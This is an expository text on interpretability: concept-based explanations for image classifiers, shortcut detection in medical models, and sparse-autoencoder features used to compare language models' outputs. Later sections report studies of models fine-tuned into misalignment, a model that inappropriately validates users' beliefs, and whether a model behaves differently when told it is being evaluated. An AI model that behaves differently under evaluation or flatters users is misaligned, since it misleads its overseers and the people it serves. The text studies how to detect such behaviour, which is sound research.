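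In a controlled test, these explanations helped people judge whether a black border around the image had affected a classifier's prediction. The researchers trained two classifiers, one that relied on the border and one that did not, and tested each explanation method with 25 participants.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
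| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants did best with the CRP explanations but rated them the least clear. Participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people find an unknown shortcut.

### Prototypes of typical decisions

To find strategies in thousands of concept vectors, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). They compute ν for every training image of a class and divide it by the sum of its absolute values, so (4, 2) becomes (0.67, 0.33). Then they fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as several overlapping clouds of points:

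p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each cloud has a centre μᵢ, a weight λᵢ for its share of the images, and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which records how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. Each centre is a prototype that represents a typical strategy. A centre is an average and may not match any real image, so the researchers illustrate it with the nearest training image.

PCX assigns a new decision to the cloud under which it is most likely. It uses the logarithm of p(ν) as an outlier score, and a low value marks an unusual decision. Suppose the relevance of "water" has a standard deviation of 0.1 around a flamingo prototype, and the relevance of "red" has one of 0.02. A picture that deviates by 0.1 on water is one standard deviation away, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1²/2 = 0.5. A picture that deviates by 0.1 on red is five standard deviations away, which lowers it by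 5²/2 = 12.5, even though both pictures are the same Euclidean distance from the prototype.

The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. For one slightly unusual flamingo, water was more relevant than in the nearest prototype and the colour red was less relevant.

A shortcut can appear as a prototype or as a group of outliers. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was the Chinese watermark that SpRAy had also found. The likelihood score would not mark pictures with this watermark as outliers, because the model normally used it. One group of outliers showed cats sitting in cartons, where the model had used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, these pictures got a prototype of their own.

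Other prototypes showed white wolves behind fences and tennis balls with dogs. The class "Windsor tie" had a prototype based on blur, because many of its training pictures were low-resolution. A blurry picture from an unrelated dataset therefore counted as a normal tie.

The covariance matrices make PCX more sensitive, but estimating them takes many images. For a layer with 512 channels, a single full matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable with few images. This makes a shortcut that occurs in only a handful of images hard to model as a separate cluster. The user must also choose the number of prototypes.

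### Why relevances separate strategies better than activations

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with activations in a test where they knew the right groups. They took eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and treated each class as a strategy. They then checked how often the method assigned new decisions to the right class, which guessing would do 12.5% of the time.

| Concept vector | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
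|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP) | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Activation, mean pooling | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Activation, max pooling | 27.5% | 39.5% | 36.1% |

A second test measured how well the method recognised decisions from animal classes it had not been fitted to. The AUROC was 71 to 83% with relevances and 54 to 61% with activations. Using Gaussian mixtures instead of k-means improved the results much less than using relevances instead of activations. With LRP relevances, k-means assigned 55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9% of the decisions correctly.

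Relevances do better partly because they leave out unused content and have a sign. Achtibat and colleagues describe four channels that all respond to buttons. In a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. If a round-button channel and a keyboard channel both have an activation of 5 in each picture, both activation vectors are (5, 5). If the channels' effects per unit of activation are 1 and −1 for the remote control and the opposite for the laptop, the relevance vectors are (5, −5) and (−5, 5).

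The animal test probably overstates the advantage for a search within one class. LRP starts from a different output for each class, so relevance vectors partly reflect which output the researchers chose to explain. For two strategies that both predict "horse", LRP starts from the same output, so they could be harder to separate.

Activations have another weakness. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) finds that in transformers, many tokens belonging to a concept score no differently from tokens outside it, and only a small group with very high scores stands out. Averaging dilutes these few scores, so max pooling should be better at detecting whether a concept is present. But in the animal test, neither form of pooling was consistently better.

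### Cars and floods

PCX was designed for classifiers, which give one label to the whole image. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends it to two models applied to drone pictures of a flood. PIDNet marks the flooded area, and YOLOv6s6 draws boxes around cars. Each flood mask or box gets its own explanation, and summing the relevance within each channel turns that explanation into a fixed-length vector.

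With four clusters, the car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group contained 11% of the training samples. Its concept vector had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars, so it pointed in almost the opposite direction. The researchers suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group. The vectors came from the beginning of the network, which may be one reason the other groups differ mainly in colour.

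Of the ten clusters from a late layer used for floods, some contained long, narrow floods, one contained widely flooded plains, and another contained small floods at street level. The summing can therefore preserve information about a flood's shape if different channels respond to different shapes.

Heydari and colleagues tested whether the relevances reflected the models' behaviour by removing or inserting channels in order of relevance on 100 validation images and measuring the change in the output. LRP, plain gradients and Grad-CAM ranked the channels well. Ranking them by activation was only slightly better than random order.

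The evidence for outlier detection is weaker. In one picture, the model mistook a roof window for a white car, and Heydari and colleagues found unusually high relevance for "white vehicle side windows". PCX marked the detection as an outlier, but the study doesn't report how many other mistakes it would catch or how many correct detections it would flag. The model was also fairly inaccurate at detecting cars, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.571. It was pretrained on another drone dataset, then trained on 435 images from the flood.

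### Choosing the axes

Using one coordinate per channel assumes that each channel stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues found a clear exception in channel 361 of a VGG-16 network. It responded to thin white watermarks in classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "mop", but also to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. A high score on this coordinate can therefore indicate a shortcut in one class and legitimate evidence in another. Analysing each class separately helps, but if a puma picture also has a watermark, the channel's summed score doesn't show how much came from the whiskers and how much from the watermark.

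The opposite problem is that several channels can encode the same concept. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that many VGG-16 channels are highly correlated, and uses k-means to group the activations within a layer instead of explaining each channel separately.

More generally, one can describe the activations a of a layer as a mixture of chosen directions:

a = U · ν

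The columns of U are the directions, and ν gives the amount of each that is present. If every direction is a single channel, ν equals a. To get relevances for other directions, one must also transform the relevance scores to the new axes.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction learned from two sets of pictures, one with the concept and one without. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, and its weight vector h is the CAV. Projecting a new picture's activations a onto h gives its score, h · a. With h = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) score 5 and (4, −3) score 0.

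Concept activation vectors (CAVs) can represent concepts that no single channel encodes. But someone must first think of the concept, collect representative examples, and find a layer where a linear boundary separates them from other images. So there won't be a CAV for a source tag that nobody has noticed.

Concepts that usually occur together are also hard to separate. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appeared almost only in pictures of men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "beard" and (0.98, 0.2) for "necktie". A photograph of a man with a beard and no tie, with activations (5, 0), scores 5 for "beard" and 4.9 for "necktie". An analyst could conclude that the model relied on neckties even if it never used them.

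**Directions without labels.** Unsupervised concept discovery looks for recurring patterns in the activations themselves. Common methods factorise a table of activations A, with one row per image and one column per channel, into two smaller tables:

A ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a direction, and each row of W contains one image's scores. For example, suppose three images have the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3). The first two channels always have the same value, so two directions are enough: (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The images' scores are then (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation both work this way, but they place different restrictions on W and H. Sparse autoencoders also learn directions without labels, but usually many more than there are channels.

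Finding directions by factorisation needs no concept labels, but the user must choose how many directions to use, and someone has to inspect them to work out what they mean. A given shortcut may not correspond to any of them. A factorisation that keeps the largest patterns can drop a tag that appears in a few pictures, or combine it with something more common.

If an important concept is missing, the remaining scores can also be misleading. *CE-FAM* (2025), which explains image decisions with a fixed list of named concepts, warns that the list may be insufficient and that irrelevant concepts may rank near the top. *Concept frustration* (2026) tested the effect of omitting a concept from models that learn labelled concepts. In a sarcasm task, one model learned only positive and negative sentiment, while another also learned the sentiment's intensity. Leaving out intensity changed how the model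 represented the other two concepts and made them less consistent with directions found by an SAE. Adding a missing concept can therefore change the meaning of existing coordinates.

### Rulers, pacemakers and other medical artifacts

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared several of these maps on 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, 10,662 images from the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some artifacts were already in the data, such as rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in X-rays. The researchers added others to a single class per dataset, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in 20% of the melanoma pictures.

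They applied SpRAy to pixel heatmaps and to relevances from a deeper layer of a ResNet50 network, where they kept each channel's largest relevance rather than the sum. For melanoma, the pixel heatmaps revealed the black circle, which always covers the same area, but not the ruler. Pictures with a ruler were scattered over the whole map. The deeper relevances formed a cluster for each artifact, and the circle's cluster was more varied than the one from pixel heatmaps. This direct comparison covers one class and one network.

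The deeper relevances also revealed band-aids, skin markers and reflections in other classes of skin lesion. For six further cases, the researchers also used PCX. The preprint, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), gives these results for convolutional networks:

| Artifact | Clusters of deeper relevances | PCX |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin | Outlier cluster | Own prototype |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | Outlier cluster | Own prototype |
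| Insertion tube, digestive tract | Cluster, but not an outlier | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker, X-ray | Outlier cluster | Spread over several prototypes |
| Increased brightness, X-ray | Outlier cluster | Own prototype |
| Static noise, ECG | Cluster, but not an outlier | Own prototype |

Looking only for outliers is risky because it can miss an artifact as common as the noise. The researchers had added the noise to half of the recordings in one class, and its prototype covered 50% of that class's test data. PCX failed on a vision transformer trained with the timestamp, where no prototype focused mainly on that artifact.

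The researchers could identify the clusters in the table because they knew which artifacts to expect. Even so, the channels behind the brightness shortcut were hard to interpret because the brightness was not obvious in the example pictures.

Once they had some pictures with an artifact, Pahde and colleagues trained a CAV to find more. The bias score of a picture is the projection of its activations onto the CAV:

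s = hᵀa

A person checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects their labels, and trains the CAV again. The researchers compared this score with the activation of the single best channel. They report average precision, which is 1 if every picture with the artifact ranks above every picture without it. For the third block of ResNet50, the results were:

| Artifact | CAV | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|
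| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Increased brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The choice of layer matters a lot. In a VGG16 network, the CAV for pacemakers had an average precision of 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. In the last block of ResNet50, a single channel detected pacemakers better than the CAV, with an average precision of 0.95 against 0.77. Some of the apparent errors were correct, because the high-scoring pictures contained a ruler or pacemaker that was missing from the labels.

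These scores use activations, so they measure whether a concept is present, not whether the model uses it. Pahde and colleagues also describe a class-specific version that uses relevances, but the figures above don't test that version.

Other experiments confirm that the models used the planted artifacts. Adding the black circle to every test picture lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 87% to 28%. Adding timestamps lowered it from 97% to 62%, and increasing the brightness lowered it from 81% to 44%. Training the models to depend less on the CAV directions raised these accuracies to 76%, 96% and 79%, so the directions captured much of what the models had relied on.

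### When location is the clue

Summing relevance over positions makes the ruler easier to find, but it could hide the aeroplane padding. Suppose a channel for plain blue has a total relevance of 4 in two pictures, all of it at the image border in one and around the aeroplane in the other. Both pictures get the same coordinate for that channel, although the first decision used the padding and the second used the sky.

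Channels may retain some information about location even after their activations are averaged over all positions. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) trained networks to predict a location in the image from these averages. This worked because different channels encoded different locations. Shuffling the channels harmed location prediction much more than object recognition. But these networks were trained to predict locations, so an ordinary classifier may not have separate channels for blue at the border and blue in the middle.

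According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a concept activation vector (CAV) can also encode where a concept appears, if the network's activations depend on position and the concept is always in the same place in the CAV's training examples. A CAV trained on tags in the lower left corner could therefore miss the same tag at the top right. This is useful if the corner is part of the shortcut, but otherwise it causes errors.

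As a compromise, CRP allows each channel to be summed within a few regions instead of over the whole image. With four quadrants, 512 channels give 2,048 coordinates. This would separate blue at the top from blue at the bottom, but it would also make the dogs on the left and right different again. Anders and colleagues clustered relevances from a deeper layer on ImageNet without any pooling, which keeps every position in that layer. For 512 channels on a 14×14 grid, this gives 100,352 coordinates per image.

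An analyst can also restore location after clustering. If a group of aeroplane pictures has a high score for blue, CRP can produce a heatmap of that channel for each picture, and a second clustering of the heatmaps on a grid can separate blue borders from blue sky. This requires the analyst to keep the original explanations and to suspect that location matters within a group that otherwise looks uniform.

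## Describing texts by the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same set of latents for every text, so the latents can serve as coordinates for texts of any length, like the words in a vocabulary vector. Unlike those words, a latent can also represent a tone or a topic.

### Encoder, decoder and labels

An SAE has two parts. For a token with activations x, the encoder calculates how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds x from those values:

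a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives a common loss for training:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x exactly with activations of (3, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 5). The penalty is 7β for the first and 5β for the second, so training favours the single latent that matches x. Other SAEs limit the number of active latents directly. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues,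 2026) allows 16 per token.

The latents come without names, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, label a latent by showing a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and asking what the first ten have in common. Goodfire tests its labels by checking whether a language model can use them to tell an activating text from a distractor. The method has trouble with many of the most influential latents, which often activate on punctuation or special tokens. The language model then tends to describe the token and miss the contextual information the latent carries.

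### One vector per text

Jiang and colleagues run each text through a "reader" model and apply an SAE to the activations of every token. The text's coordinate for latent i is that latent's highest activation on any token t:

vᵢ = maxₜ aᵢ(t)

For some analyses they then set every positive entry to 1. In an invented example with four latents, text A is "Sorry, I can't help." and text B is "I can't share the recipe, but let me know if you'd like another." If every word and punctuation mark is a token, A has 6 tokens and B has 15.

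| Latent | Active tokens in A | Active tokens in B | Maximum in A, B | As 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Sorry 4 | none | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Refusal | can't 5, help 6 | can't 5, share 2 | 6, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Food | none | recipe 7 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| Offer of more help | none | let 3, know 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 1 |

The vectors are (4, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 7, 6), and their cosine distance is 0.60. If each nonzero value is replaced with 1, the vectors share one of the four latents active in at least one text, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. Both the original and the binary vectors lose the order of the tokens and the number of times each latent was active. A longer text also gives each latent more chances to fire by accident.

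Clavié and colleagues built a search engine on SAE latents and got slightly but consistently better results by summing activations over tokens than by taking the maximum, probably because repeated weak activations also count as evidence. They then took square roots and corrected for text length.

Latents that are active in almost every text can dominate a comparison. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, addressed this when they matched entries across different systems, such as the same maths problem written for two proof checkers. They averaged each latent over the tokens and multiplied it by a weight for its rarity:

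weight = log(N / (1 + n)), or 0 if this is negative,

where n is the number of entries, out of N, in which the latent is active. With N = 1,000, a latent active in 999 entries gets a weight of 0, and one active in 9 entries gets about 4.6. Without these weights, the SAE vectors did worse than the model's ordinary averaged activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. With them, they did better on every task for Gemma-2-9B and on all but one for Llama-3.1-8B. The same weighting might make an uncommon shortcut easier to find, but it would also amplify rare latents that fire by mistake.

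### Comparing the answers of different models

Jiang and colleagues processed the texts with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the model's layer 50 activations from chatbot conversations. The SAE has 65,536 latents.

To compare two collections of texts, the method takes the share of texts in which each latent is active and subtracts one collection's share from the other's. With more than two collections, it subtracts the highest share among the others from the share in the collection of interest. If a latent is active in 60% of one model's answers and in 35% and 20% of two other models' answers, the difference is 25 percentage points. A language model relabels up to 200 latents with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. It then checks each hypothesis against every answer, using a separate prompt.

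The researchers first tested this on known differences between film genres and between chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 scored the top five latents as matching the known difference (1), related to it (0.5) or unrelated (0). The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 instead read both collections and described the main difference, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the SAE had no clear advantage in these simple cases.

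It did better when the researchers compared one model with nine others. Grok-4 offered further help in 46 percentage points more of its answers than the next model, GPT-5. The two baselines had a language model list the differences between individual answers and then either summarise or cluster them. The clustering baseline also found Grok-4's habit, but on average the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences, and in these comparisons more of them passed the check. The SAE also needed fewer tokens:

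| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without an added system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because each SAE vector can be reused, while the baselines must process the answers again for every comparison.

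In the last comparison, the system prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash either that it was being evaluated or that it was deployed in production. Compared with no prompt, the evaluation prompt raised the share of answers that explicitly stated the goal of a coding task by 23 percentage points, and the deployment prompt raised the share that broke problems into steps by 18 points. Since both prompts made the answers more structured, this experiment doesn't show that the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

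*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) later compared improved versions of both approaches, using 1,000 real user prompts to generate hypotheses and 500 others to test them. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but the SAE's hypotheses stayed closer to individual tokens. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method's hypothesis was that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were correct, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

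The researchers also compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Kempf and colleagues also point out a problem with ranking hypotheses by the difference in frequency. If a behaviour appears for a share f of the prompts, and the predicted model shows it more strongly in a share acc of those cases, the difference is

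f · (2 · acc − 1).

The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so its difference is 3.4 percentage points. A habit that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time has a difference of 10 points. Jiang and colleagues only consider latents whose frequencies differ by more than 3 points, so they would probably miss a harmful strategy used in 1% of answers.

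### Finding ten planted texts among a thousand

SAE vectors can also reveal unexpected combinations within one collection. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of latents that occur together more often than chance, measured by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log(p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))) / −log p(i, j)

p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both are. If two latents are each active in 10 of 1,000 texts, and these are the same ten, the NPMI is 1. If they share only five texts, it is 0.74, and if they are independent, it is 0. Many pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

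To test this, the researchers added ten artificial texts to 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training data for language models. They did this for three kinds of artificial text: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted combination each time. A language model that read the whole collection and listed up to ten correlations was less reliable, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In a larger test with ten batches of 1,000 texts, 1% of them planted, the language model found the baseball combination in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one.

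This test measures whether relevant pairs appear among the candidates, not whether an analyst would notice them. The researchers identified the relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords such as "Croatian", "Slavic" and "emoji". The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and even after filtering, someone has to decide which ones matter. The dictionary must also contain suitable latents. A smaller SAE with about 16,000 latents had none labelled "Croatian" or "Slavic", and the researchers found none of the combinations with it.

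A more convincing case, without planted texts, comes from 10,000 examples of the training data for the language model Tulu-3. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with a latent for "hope" in the answer. Many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. The language-model baseline missed this correlation.

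A pattern in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it, so the researchers tested Tulu-3 on new prompts. It used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. The researchers got the hypothesis from the SAE and used the new prompts to find which cues triggered the phrase.

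### Clustering and searching by style

Ordinary text embeddings also give every text a vector of fixed length, but their coordinates have no readable meaning. With an SAE, an analyst can choose coordinates by their labels. To group 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by reasoning style, Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 latents whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". They then converted the vectors to zeros and ones and applied spectral clustering to the Jaccard similarities between them.

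Solutions in one SAE cluster used words like "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight to the calculations. Clustering ordinary embeddings instead grouped the problems by subject, such as time, money or counting objects. The researchers had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions. Its choices matched the SAE clusters for 55% to 75% of the solutions and the ordinary clusters for 42% to 98%, so the SAE clusters were not always easier to tell apart.

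Choosing latents by label requires knowing what to look for. It can also fail when the aim is clear. The researchers could not find settings that sorted tweets by sentiment or emotion. They suggest the dictionary may contain many more latents for one emotion than for another. If it had 50 for sadness and two for surprise, differences between kinds of sadness would outweigh the difference between sadness and surprise. For the same reason, a strategy that the SAE represents with many latents could split into several clusters.

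The queries in the search experiments described properties of a text, such as "the model's response is repetitive". An ordinary embedding found texts *about* repetition, while the SAE found texts that repeated themselves. The table shows mean average precision over 30 to 50 queries per collection. The baseline is OpenAI's embedding model, with a language model writing example phrases for each query.

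| Collection (10,000 texts each) | Embedding with example phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The combination was best on every collection except the reasoning traces, so the two methods seem to find partly different texts.

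### The reader did not write the text

All these vectors describe what Llama detects in a finished text, even if Grok-4 or GPT-5 wrote it. They can therefore be used to compare models whose internals are secret, but they don't explain those models' decisions. Suppose one model solves a problem and another copies the answer from a grader's key, and both write "The answer is 42." Llama produces the same vector for both because the text is identical.

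The reader may also lack context. Kempf and colleagues note that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompt, which supplies the context but not the writer's reasons. They still took the maximum only over the answer's tokens.

A second fine-tuned model from their study had learned to assume that the user is a woman, but neither the SAE method nor the language-model method discovered this. The assumption was relevant to few of the prompts, and it rarely affected the answers even to those. The researchers think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

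The alternatives are to apply an SAE to the model under study and to replace activations with attributions:

| Model | Coordinates | What the vector describes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | Activations | What the reader detects in the text |
| Model under study | Activations | What the model represented internally |
| Model under study | Attributions | What made the model's output more or less likely |

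The second option requires access to the model's activations and an SAE that fits them. Fine-tuned versions of one model can often share an SAE. For example, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses an SAE with about 2 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o, to compare activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Earlier work examined the latents whose activation increased most, several of which represented misaligned personas. This paper examines those that decreased most and finds latents for helpful assistant personas, which a list of increases alone would miss.

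Models with different architectures have different activations, so one model's SAE can't be applied directly to another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead uses crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary from the activations of two models.

### Replacing activations with attributions

Even the activations of the right model only show what was present, as the question about Kobe Bryant's state capital illustrated. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular completion. For latent i and prompt token t, the attribution is

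δᵢ(t) = −(gₜ · dᵢ) · ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ).

dᵢ is the latent's direction, aₜ the model's activations on the token and ā their average over many prompts. The gradient gₜ shows how the loss on the completion would change with the activations, and a lower loss means a more likely completion. A latent thus scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the completion more likely. The researchers average the scores over all tokens of the prompt, so prompts of any length get vectors with the same coordinates.

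They then take two completions of the same prompt, one misaligned and one not, and subtract their attributions. Here is an invented example:

| Latent | Activation above average | Attribution, misaligned completion | Attribution, aligned completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Outrage | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The medicine latent is more active, but it supports both completions almost equally. The prompt is the same in both cases, so activations on it can't separate them, and the whole difference comes from the gradient.

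The researchers tested two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes inappropriately validated a user's beliefs. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected 100 latents by attribution and 100 by the difference in activation from a separate, aligned model. They then strengthened or weakened each latent while a model wrote new answers, and GPT-5 graded the results. In both cases, more of the latents selected by attribution changed the behaviour than those selected by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

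The same latent, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The two behaviours would be hard to tell apart in a search that used only this latent.

The attribution formula treats a latent's effect as proportional to its activation, which is a poor approximation where the model's response levels off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged over completions they had already sorted into good and bad. Their results support using attribution to explain a known behaviour, but they did not cluster individual attribution vectors to look for unknown behaviours.

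They recommend calculating attributions only for completions that the model itself produced. Applying the formula to a separate reader model would show why that model assigns the text a high probability, not why another model wrote it.

The best pooling rule may also change. Goodfire found that summing attributions over tokens reliably identified latents that could change the model's output, while taking the maximum was much less reliable.

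### Missing descriptions

Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in the Llama 3.3 70B SAE. They suggest that the other 4,015 (6.1%) may lack descriptions because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. But Goodfire reports removing about 3.5% of this SAE's features, or roughly 2,300, including "dead" ones that are never active. Removing harmful features can therefore account for little more than half of the missing descriptions.

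Even a few missing latents could matter, because Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, which are among the things a search for misaligned strategies should find. An analyst can replace a missing description by examining texts that activate the latent, but if the latent itself is gone, the behaviour can appear only through related latents, such as those for tone or topic.

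Some results fit the concern about missing latents. In the search experiments on the Pile, the SAE's average precision was only 0.06 for sexually explicit text, against 0.44 for the embedding baseline, and 0.18 for angry or hostile language, against 0.46. Kempf and colleagues used a public SAE for the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and it partly described the harmful financial advice as "simplified or overly confident". But neither result proves that missing latents were the cause. The SAE did just as badly on questions about programming, with an average precision of 0.20 against the baseline's 0.76, and its hypotheses about harmless differences were also often indirect.

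The SAE does have some harm-related latents. Neuronpedia, which generates its own labels for this SAE, describes one as "provide harmful output". Such a latent can help an analyst find suspicious texts, but a search that finds nothing harmful is only weak evidence that the collection contains nothing harmful. An analyst can check for missing latents by adding a few texts with a known harmful behaviour to the collection, as the researchers did with the Croatian texts, and testing whether any latent separates them from the rest.

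## Whether feature dictionaries give stable coordinates

The SAE that had no latent for "Croatian" missed a pattern that a larger SAE found in the same texts, so what a search finds depends partly on the dictionary. A reliable coordinate system needs the same axes every time, no missing axes, and axes that neither split one concept nor merge several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties unique, complete and atomic, and calls a set of latents with all three canonical.

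| Property | Requirement | Problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Training again gives the same axes | Results depend on the training run |
| Complete | Every relevant concept has an axis | Inputs that differ only in a missing concept look alike |
| Atomic | No axis breaks down into simpler ones | Inputs that share one part can look unrelated |

### Moving latents between dictionaries

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model and layer. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so they can add a latent without retraining. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error is novel, meaning the smaller dictionary lacked its information, while one that raises the error is redundant.

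Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and an SAE has only the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs the activations as (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and activation 4 lowers the error to 0. Adding a second copy of the first latent instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 25.

The researchers used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified latents by the cosine similarity between their directions. A latent counted as novel if its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

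By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs for the smaller SAE but only 0.29 higher for the larger one, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

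### Taking latents apart

Some redundant latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 SAE with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

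The latent for "Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and chose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The experiment is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but the meta-latents may not be either.

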